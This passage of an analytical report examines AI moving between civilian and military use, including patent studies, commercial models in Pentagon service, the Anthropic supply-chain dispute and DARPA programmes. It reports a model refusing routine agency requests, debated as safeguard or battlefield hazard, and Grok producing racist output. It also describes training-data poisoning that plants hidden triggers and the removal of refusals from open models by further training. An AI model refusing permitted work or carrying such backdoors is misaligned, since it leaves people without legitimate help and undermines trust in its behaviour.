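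Howell and colleagues think open awards work because firms can offer the military something they are already developing for private customers. Investors learn from the award that a very large buyer is interested. If this explanation is right, much of the technology is moving from civilian to military use, and the civilian sector may get mostly money and encouragement in return. Venture capital is also an imprecise measure of civilian success. Anduril, the paper's example of a new entrant, has plenty of venture capital but makes military equipment. It won an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

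Some of the crowding in that Moretti and colleagues found may come from firms preparing to sell more to the armed forces. Howell and colleagues cite Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), who found that firms put more of their own money into research after winning a government research contract, because the contract may lead to later orders without competition. Moretti and colleagues ruled out a general rise in military buying as the main cause, but a research contract can also give firms an idea of what the military will buy next.

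The grants show that the terms of a contract can greatly affect the chance of a transfer. If a contract specifies a replacement for silver paint on fighter aircraft, for example, the product will have few other customers. However, the programme contains no classified projects, so it provides little evidence about secret work.

### What patents show about AI

Patents cite earlier inventions that they resemble or build on, and researchers treat these citations as traces of knowledge moving from one inventor to another. Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, used them to look for AI moving between civilian and military industry in the European Union. (The lead author, Stefka Schmid, is not the Schmid who wrote the 2017 study of military patents.)

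The researchers collected 5,365 patents published between January 2008 and June 2018. They classified one AI patent class, which covers computing methods such as neural networks, as civilian and the weapons and ammunition classes as military. Only 724 of the patents cited other patents, and none of their 2,438 citations linked an AI patent to a weapons patent.

They also mapped citations between German patents and companies, this time sorting the companies by their business. A company counted as military if, for example, arms made up more than half its sales. Most of the AI citations were between civilian companies. In one case a defence company, Airbus, cited another, Lockheed Martin, and in three cases a civilian company cited a defence company. Weapons makers mostly cited each other or themselves. Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, cited its own patents 231 times.

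Schmid and colleagues say their results contradict the idea that AI passes easily from civilian to military industry. That claim is too strong for their data. Only 1,890 of the citations came from weapons patents. If AI patents were 1 in 1,000 of the patents a weapons inventor might cite, and weapons inventors cited them as often as any others, the expected number of AI citations would be about two. There would be roughly a 15 percent chance of seeing none. The AI patent class is also narrow. A patent for a missile that recognises its target with a neural network might be classified only under weapons, and image recognition has its own classes.

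Schmid and colleagues did find AI in both the civilian and military units of the Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. They compared 13 documents about its projects. Descriptions of military projects put more weight on accuracy and robustness, while those of civilian projects put more weight on whether people could understand the system's reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that 13 documents from one institute are not a representative sample. But the example shows how a patent study can miss a transfer, because researchers at the same institute can share work without citing each other's patents.

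People who change jobs also take knowledge with them. A 2021 paper by the same group of researchers used LinkedIn profiles to trace careers across defence and civilian employers. This approach is closer to Branscomb's view that technology travels mainly through people. But a job move shows only that someone could have carried knowledge across, and an engineer who moves from a defence firm to a bank may use none of it there. People in secret work may also leave the details off their profiles or have no profile.

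### AI since foundation models

The patent sample ends more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it covers AI before foundation models. A new patent study might not find much more, because these models change hands in ways that produce few patents.

European patent law doesn't protect software as such. An applicant has to show that a program has some further technical effect, and many developers don't bother, or prefer to keep their methods as trade secrets. An armed force can adapt an open model, which anyone can download and modify, or pay for access to a model over the internet, without filing or citing a patent. Patents record only new inventions, so they don't capture this kind of use. If the force's engineers do invent something, the government can keep the patent secret. Even ordinary applications normally stay unpublished for 18 months, which is a long time in AI.

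In *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, Gao and Ding (2026) examined whether the war that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014 had changed what research Estonia funded. They analysed the descriptions of 17,952 research projects recorded in Estonia between 2000 and 2019. They built a vocabulary for "dual-use" research by comparing abstracts about war and crises with other abstracts from the same fields and years, then scored each project by how closely its wording matched that vocabulary.

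After 2014 the dual-use scores rose but explicit language about war did not, so a search for words like "weapon" would have missed the change. Computer science, energy and engineering were among the fields with the largest increases.

The scores reflect what applicants wrote, and applicants may describe the same work differently when they think funders care about security. Gao and Ding also count uses in civilian emergencies as dual use, which is broader than the civilian-military sense, and they have no comparison country. Their study isn't specific to AI, and its data end before ChatGPT's release. But researchers could apply the method to newer grants, including grants for unpatented work. Procurement records, such as the tenders that the Chinese armed forces publish, come closer to showing a transfer because they record an attempt to buy something.

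### What the studies measure

Each kind of study uses something countable in place of the transfer itself.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private research spending | Whether firms do more research when governments do | Whether the extra research is civilian |
| Productivity | Whether the economy gets more from the same labour and equipment | Which technology was responsible, and gains that arrive after the study ends |
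| Patent citations | Links between published inventions | Software, secret work, and use without invention |
| Job moves | Chances for people to carry knowledge across | Whether they used it |
| Project descriptions | What researchers say they intend to do | What they did, and who adopted it |

The spending studies can find large effects while the patent study finds almost none because they measure different things. Suppose a radar contract pays for an engineer's training, and her employer later puts its own money into a camera that spots faulty parts in a factory. Moretti and colleagues would count that money as private research. Schmid and colleagues would find nothing unless the camera's patent cited an earlier military patent. They would also count a civilian patent that cited a military one, even if it never led to a product.

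The studies also differ in the periods, technologies and questions they cover. The spending data run from 1987 to 2009 and include every kind of technology, especially aerospace. The patents run from 2008 to 2018 and concern one branch of computing. Moretti and colleagues looked at the effects of military money, whereas Schmid and colleagues were largely testing whether weapons makers draw on civilian AI. Defence contracts could have stimulated a lot of private aerospace research in the 1990s even if no German arms company cited work on neural networks in 2015.

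The spending studies have a clear advantage over case histories because they estimate a counterfactual. Moretti and colleagues can estimate roughly how much less firms would have spent on research without the public funds, though not whether a particular technology would have existed. The method may also reveal little about AI companies if their military contracts are small compared with their other revenue.

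In the formula for expected harm, these studies mainly help estimate whether a transfer happens and, very loosely, how many people end up using the technology. They contain nothing about the probability of failure or misuse, or about the damage that follows.

Measured productivity can even rise when a technology does harm. When American farmers sprayed DDT and harvested more cotton from the same land and labour, their measured productivity went up. The figures didn't include the dead fish and birds, because these weren't sold. An economist in the 1950s who judged DDT only by farm productivity would probably have called it a very successful spin-off.

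## Civilian AI models in military use

AI companies built ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok mainly for office workers, programmers and the public. The US armed forces used versions of all four in 2026, and Chinese military researchers have adapted models that anyone can download. This spin-on, or transfer from civilian to military use, requires no factory and produces few patents, but contracts, tenders and one lawsuit document it in some detail.

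### How a model reaches an armed force

A commercial model usually enters military service through a contract with its developer or with a defence contractor that builds the model into the contractor's own product. Claude entered service in the second way. American defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a lawsuit by Anthropic, Claude's developer. The order is an unusually good source because neither side disputed most of the facts in it.

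The model then has to run on computers that the government trusts with its data. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", and Level 5 covers its most sensitive unclassified data. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 officials authorised Claude for Levels 4 and 5. This vetting is mainly about spies and leaks, so a model can pass it and still give wrong answers.

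Developers may also adapt the model, because the commercial version refuses some requests that are routine in government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, was using ordinary Claude, which turned down some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Claude Gov has different safeguards:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
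|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Trained to follow human values and intentions | A dedicated version, tailored to national security work |
| **Monitoring** | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic can't see, and cannot intervene |
| **Usage policy** | The full list of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, with offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection allowed |

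The military usage policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban and could not directly see how the department used the model. Hickey had warned that a company's safeguards might not carry over when its model moved to a military network, and in this case the company's means of detecting violations did not.

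A model's military capabilities depend on the data and tools connected to it. Many American units plan strikes with the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software firm Palantir owns and licenses to the armed forces. Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes language models as among the tools that turn this data into targeting recommendations. A general-purpose chatbot connected to Maven is therefore part of a targeting system, even if its developer has not changed its code.

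### GenAI.mil

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to help develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. The Pentagon didn't specify the missions, so an outside assessor could not have listed the settings needed to estimate the risk.

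Around the same time, an update to xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused it to produce racist and antisemitic comments. Testing the previous version would not have revealed this behavior. A military customer can reduce this problem by testing updates before installing them, but it has to use an older model in the meantime.

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was the first model on the site, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Claude had not been added, because of the dispute described below. All three models on the site had clearance for Impact Level 5. ChatGPT had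 gone through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

GenAI.mil is ordinarily used for paperwork. Its military version of ChatGPT is meant for unclassified documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one suggested use is filling out travel forms. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), one official said he had told staff not to bring him a product they hadn't run through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil couldn't read an inbox or run agents. These are two anonymous opinions, but they suggest that in September the site was still much less connected than the commercial products.

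Expected harm should be estimated separately for GenAI.mil and Maven. GenAI.mil has far more potential users, and most of its errors probably waste time or money. Maven presumably has fewer users, but its errors can kill people. A single failure rate for "military use" would mostly reflect routine tasks such as filling in travel forms, and would reveal very little about targeting. Use of one system can also affect the other, if a planner drafts an unclassified document on GenAI.mil and a colleague relies on it when using Maven.

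### The Anthropic dispute

The department and Anthropic fell out while discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025, during those talks, the department asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

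Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He thought such weapons might eventually be vital to national defence, and said the department had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. He would object to surveillance even if the models worked perfectly, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life.

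Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or to use weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. He objected to letting a company dictate the terms of military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, later defended the department's position on practical grounds, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system they depend on.

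The two sides said similar things about autonomous weapons but disagreed about who should decide when they were safe to use. They may also have meant different things by surveillance, since Parnell called it illegal and Amodei was worried about the kinds that are legal.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security. He refused on 26 February. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on the two uses. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies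 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court ruled on the designation under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic in a first ruling on 26 March and in a full judgment on 27 August. The government had originally argued that Anthropic could reach its technology through a back door after delivery. By August it had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was relying on its distrust of the company. Lin held that the department could choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and she issued a permanent injunction.

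The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. This law covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, and the majority decided that the person needn't intend harm. The risk that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives was enough. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*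 (2026).

Anthropic treated the model's refusals as a safeguard, while the Pentagon treated them as a hazard. A refusal prevents harm when a member of the public asks for something dangerous, but it could cause harm in the middle of a battle. Both risks belong in an assessment, though neither side has published a probability for the risk it emphasizes.

The evidence was also thin. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the CDC episode. If so, the court judged the military's version of Claude by how a different, commercial version behaved at a civilian agency. The majority also cited Anthropic's reported claim that a possible operation would violate its terms, which is better evidence about the company but not about the model. A test of Claude Gov on realistic military requests would have been more useful than either.

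On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that developers won't adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no decision. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts under one law, but the California injunction blocks the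 wider ban under the other.

#### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon began moving its systems off Claude without waiting for the courts. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of its classified systems had switched, that the Maven work had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In late October, Toh and Mullins doubted that the armed forces had removed Claude completely. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, which seems right, since a buyer with several suppliers can drop one that fails.

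But each replacement puts a new model into an existing system, so it needs its own tests. Michael said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but neither popularity nor speed is a measure of accuracy.

OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits appear similar to the two that the department rejected from Anthropic. The wording may explain why the department accepted one set and not the other, since a clause is consistent with "all lawful uses" only if it bans nothing beyond what the law already forbids. A short public summary isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI's clauses go further than that.

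### Chinese contracts and open models

The best public evidence on China comes from procurement notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two of these contracts, nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that reported no state ownership. The others included state-owned defence companies, research institutes and universities.

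Three-quarters is a share of the suppliers, and it could differ greatly from their share of contracts or spending, because one large state-owned company can win dozens of awards. A firm with no state ownership may also do most of its business with the military, so its technology may not be civilian. Public notices also leave out the most secret work. Even so, the study found thousands of purchases in two years, many from firms outside the traditional defence industry. The patent study by Schmid and colleagues covered different countries and dates, but the contrast between the two is consistent with the suspicion that most of this transfer doesn't show up in patents.

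An armed force can use an open model without a contract with its developer. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military intelligence, by training it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban. Meta called the Llama version outdated and the use unauthorised. Within days it announced a policy change that allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

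By 2025, the Chinese armed forces had access to good domestic open models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters found a dozen of their tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. The tenders show what the military wanted to buy, and the Llama paper showed that researchers had built something, but neither shows that soldiers rely on such models.

Closed models can also be useful to a foreign military. C4ISRNET reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. Such training transfers the knowledge in a model's answers, even though the model itself stays on its owner's computers.

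Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can't monitor how it is used and has little means of enforcing the usage policy. The model will still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but further training can remove those refusals. An assessor should therefore assume that armed forces the developer never approved will obtain an open model, and will probably use it without most of its safeguards.

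### What company tests leave out

*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that the debate about AI and weapons wrongly concentrated on whether a model might help somebody make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and to choose targets, and mistakes in those uses were already killing people.

Khlaaf and her co-authors also see risks in the training data. Developers train foundation models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which includes personal information. A military user can exploit that information to profile and locate people, and so can an enemy with access to the same commercial model. Limits on computing power, a popular tool of AI policy, do little to prevent this because even small models contain such data. Enemies can also plant text on the internet for developers to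 collect. The researchers concluded that armed forces should keep their systems separate from commercial foundation models, and that developers should keep personal information out of training data.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting about 250 malicious documents in training data could create a hidden trigger in models of every size they tested. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. An army that uses civilian models still inherits this weakness from their supply chain.

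The evidence on targeting is less direct. Khlaaf and her co-authors cite Israeli systems used in Gaza, such as Lavender, which reportedly rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Because nobody has shown that Lavender was a commercial foundation model, the case is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would make targeting errors, though it is good evidence of how much harm such errors can do.

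The companies' priorities are also defensible. A successful biological attack might kill millions of people, so even a small probability of one justifies a lot of testing, which developers can do without knowing military secrets. The narrow scope is harmful only if someone treats the results as findings about targeting.

That is roughly the subject of the later paper by Khlaaf and West. They argue that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with looser methods of their own, and that these are no substitute for defence assurance, the process by which an armed force establishes that a system is acceptably safe for its purpose. The American military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, shows the difference:

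1. Engineers list the hazards of a particular system in the place where people will use it.
2. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.
3. They redesign the system or add protections to reduce the worst risks.
4. A named official accepts whatever risk remains.

A company's capability test may find that a model gives no useful help to someone trying to build a bomb, but that result doesn't show whether the model can tell a troop convoy from a line of buses. The company can't easily fill in the missing steps itself. Anthropic, for example, couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Only the armed force using the model knows the mission, the data and the people involved.

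Khlaaf and West go further and blame talk of an AI arms race for lowering the safety standard that officials will accept. This claim is harder to establish because, although Pentagon leaders have used the language of a race, they might have wanted to move fast without encouragement from AI companies.

### Human review, testing and accuracy

Defenders of military use have three main replies to these criticisms. The most common is that a person checks the output. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every target.

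How much human review helps depends on how many errors it catches. In a hypothetical case where a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors leave 20, while hurried reviewers who catch only 20 percent leave 80. Reviewers will also catch fewer errors if they see only the image that misled the software, because it may well mislead them too. Common-cause failures of this kind also undermined early reactor estimates.

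Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, sometimes with suggestions from an AI or a human analyst. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so trained analysts might do better, but the result suggests that a short training course could make some reviewers worse.

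Military testing is a stronger reply because testers can use the real data and simulate a real enemy, which the company's tests can't do. The security testing of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil counts as this kind of testing only if it also covered the quality of the answers. Military testers may not get the time and staff they need. In 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half.

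If AI is more accurate than the people it assists, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths, but there is some evidence against assuming that it is. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. That was older image-recognition software, and newer systems may be much better. The drop in snow is the more lasting lesson because it shows how much weather alone can change a system's failure rate.

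Better accuracy doesn't guarantee less harm. If software halves the error rate but lets commanders strike three times as many targets, the number of errors rises by half. Whether that happens depends on orders and strategy, which no test of the model can measure.

### The GAO review

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a rare look at how the Pentagon manages these risks. It surveyed 10 officials, each responsible for one AI project, out of more than 300 projects in the department. The projects do things like identifying targets automatically and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by NPR, gives the main results:

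| What officials told the GAO | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's "Responsible AI" tenets | 4 |
| They didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The six tenets come from a 2021 memo and call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Most of the teams had at least begun to implement them, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that people should implement the memo but had never made it a formal instruction.

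Six projects identified risks, which may mean their teams are doing their jobs well. The other four might be safer, or they might have had less scrutiny. The answers about requirements and monitoring are more worrying, because builders usually work to the requirements, and a model that passes its tests can still fail later when the enemy or the weather changes.

The GAO's ten projects are too few to represent all 300. Even if the GAO had drawn them at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about one in eight to three in four. The survey also covered military AI in general, so it doesn't show how many of these projects used commercial foundation models. Still, its findings are a reason not to assume that the Pentagon's own process always catches what a company's tests leave out.

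Hegseth doesn't accept that such gaps are a reason to slow down. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". He could be right about some projects, particularly if a rival would otherwise gain a decisive lead, but judging that requires somebody to estimate the risk from imperfect alignment. The office that helps teams apply the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and define its AI oversight office's responsibilities more clearly, but it had done neither by 22 October.

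## Military AI research and systems in civilian use

The Pentagon now buys its AI from civilian companies, but it paid for much of the field's early research, mostly through the agency now called DARPA, which funds high-risk projects. One early project was Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972. It used computer vision and language processing to make sense of its surroundings and decide what to do, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Shakey stayed in the laboratory, but in 1968 its engineers published A*, which video games and route planners still use to find the shortest route.

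### Four DARPA projects

Foundation models learn from text on the internet, which grew out of ARPANET, a computer network that started in 1969 and was not itself an AI project. DARPA paid for nearly all of ARPANET. A civilian agency, the National Science Foundation, built its successor in the 1980s, and private companies took over in 1995. Civilians might have built something similar anyway, since Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently devised the same method of splitting messages into packets. ARPANET's first users were researchers who mostly trusted each other, so its designers did little to protect them from one another. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and, by a common estimate, disabled a tenth of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

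DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. The program aimed to build a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles, but it produced none of them as planned. Companies did most of the work of turning research on parallel computing and speech recognition, much of it funded by DARPA, into civilian products. The program also funded driverless vans at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1995, two of the university's researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98 percent of the way.

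Siri, Apple's voice assistant, came from a project called CALO. DARPA paid SRI and its partners roughly $150 million between 2003 and 2008 to build an assistant that could learn to manage schedules and documents. SRI then set up a company whose founders included one of CALO's lead engineers. The company raised about $24 million from private investors, and Apple bought it in 2010. Google had already launched spoken search for the iPhone in 2008, so phones would probably have gained voice assistants without DARPA, perhaps a little later. The move to phones created a new risk, because a phone can start listening by mistake. In 2019 the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors had heard private conversations recorded this way.

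DARPA spent much less on its driverless-car races, paying $5.5 million in prizes plus grants to some teams. In 2001 Congress had ordered the Pentagon to make a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) calls that timetable overly aggressive. In DARPA's first race, in 2004, no vehicle got farther than eight miles along a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished the 2005 race, and in 2007 DARPA moved the event to mock city streets. Google hired engineers from the leading teams, and their project became Waymo, which sells rides in driverless cars. Private investors have since spent billions on the technology. German researchers had driven a largely automated Mercedes from Munich to Denmark in 1995, so DARPA probably sped up the development of driverless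 cars but did not make them possible.

The desert courses used in the DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles had no pedestrians. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona, and federal investigators found that its software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

### Software: the AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a civilian health research agency. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. They worked on open-source programs, which anyone can read and reuse, and which much critical infrastructure depends on. To compete in the final, teams had to agree to release their systems for civilian use (DARPA, 2024).

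Of 42 teams, seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
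| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

A task in the final cost about $152 on average. The 86 percent applies only to planted flaws, since nobody knows how many real ones the systems missed. The systems also repaired 11 of the 18 real flaws. According to the news site CyberScoop, all 11 were in Java programs, and the systems repaired none of the six flaws in C programs.

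DARPA has since confirmed the release of all seven systems, but they were not easy to use because the teams had built them around the contest's own computing set-up. *OSS-CRS* (2026) reports that the winning system had to be separated from that set-up before it could run elsewhere. The system then found 10 previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects.

The scoring rules also suited a contest better than ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues report that a team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only about 6 percent of its score on a challenge. Volunteers who maintain open-source programs, however, lose an evening's work to a false report.

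The finalists adapted their systems, and DARPA offered them more prize money for repairing real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One team, Trail of Bits, has also worked with the US health department to fix flaws in medical devices. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to take part. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others thought their own security staff were enough.

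An attacker could use the same systems to find flaws and never report them. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could also give attackers an advantage. This is hard to prevent when the systems are openly released, and their low cost helps small criminal groups as well as small hospitals. Defenders also have an extra step, because a fix protects nobody until people install it, as the WannaCry attack showed.

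DARPA can count the flaws its finalists report, but attackers don't publish their results. The 83 flaws are therefore good evidence that the release helped defenders, but they don't show whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

The added risk from DARPA's release also depends on what attackers could have used instead. The language models inside these systems were commercial, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 of credit for the final. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models that were good at finding flaws, though these cost much more to run. The military programme therefore took civilian technology, added to it and released the result. DARPA mainly contributed the prizes (it planned $29.5 million in all), the test problems and the rule about release. Without the contest, both defenders and attackers would probably have had similar tools somewhat later and at a higher price.

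### Data

Military data can also reach civilians. In 2019 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit released xBD, a dataset of satellite images taken before and after disasters, with labels showing how badly each of about 850,000 buildings was damaged. Researchers trained damage-mapping models on it, and rescue teams used one after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. A commercial satellite company supplied the images, so the unit's main contribution was organising and paying for the labels.

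Most military data is under much tighter control. A White House memo of April 2025 told agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent, but it exempted national security systems, where much depends on the contract. A legal overview on Mondaq advises that contracts state clearly whether a company may use government or contractor data to train or improve its models. It adds that a company that does no training may still keep prompts, answers and logs.

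A rule proposed by the General Services Administration, which runs a government-wide purchasing programme, could restrict reuse further. According to the Mondaq overview, the government might own a company's modifications and customisations, with no corresponding rights for the company. Under a strict version of the rule, a firm that adapted its model to read damaged maintenance records for an agency couldn't sell the same adaptation to an airline.

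In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data, which their models could previously only read. The training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of the model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* adds that the resulting models would be separate versions for military use.

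Keeping the versions separate matters because a model can repeat passages from its training data, but separation would not stop every transfer. An engineer who learned in the classified data centre that a particular training method improves accuracy would still know this after returning to work on the civilian product.

Ukraine shares its data more freely, at least with allies. It has millions of hours of drone footage from the war, and in January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train their AI models on Ukrainian combat data. That month Ukraine also announced a secure data platform, built with Palantir, where developers could train and test systems for intercepting drones. These are transfers between armed forces and their suppliers. A supplier that trained a model to recognise vehicles from the footage might later want to use it in traffic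 cameras, but would need its agreement with Ukraine to allow this.

Military footage might not be much use for training civilian systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that military datasets have different goals and constraints from civilian ones. A model trained on armoured vehicles in muddy fields will have had few examples of delivery vans at traffic lights. It may also have learned to classify a vehicle under a tree as suspicious.

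### Policing, borders and disaster response

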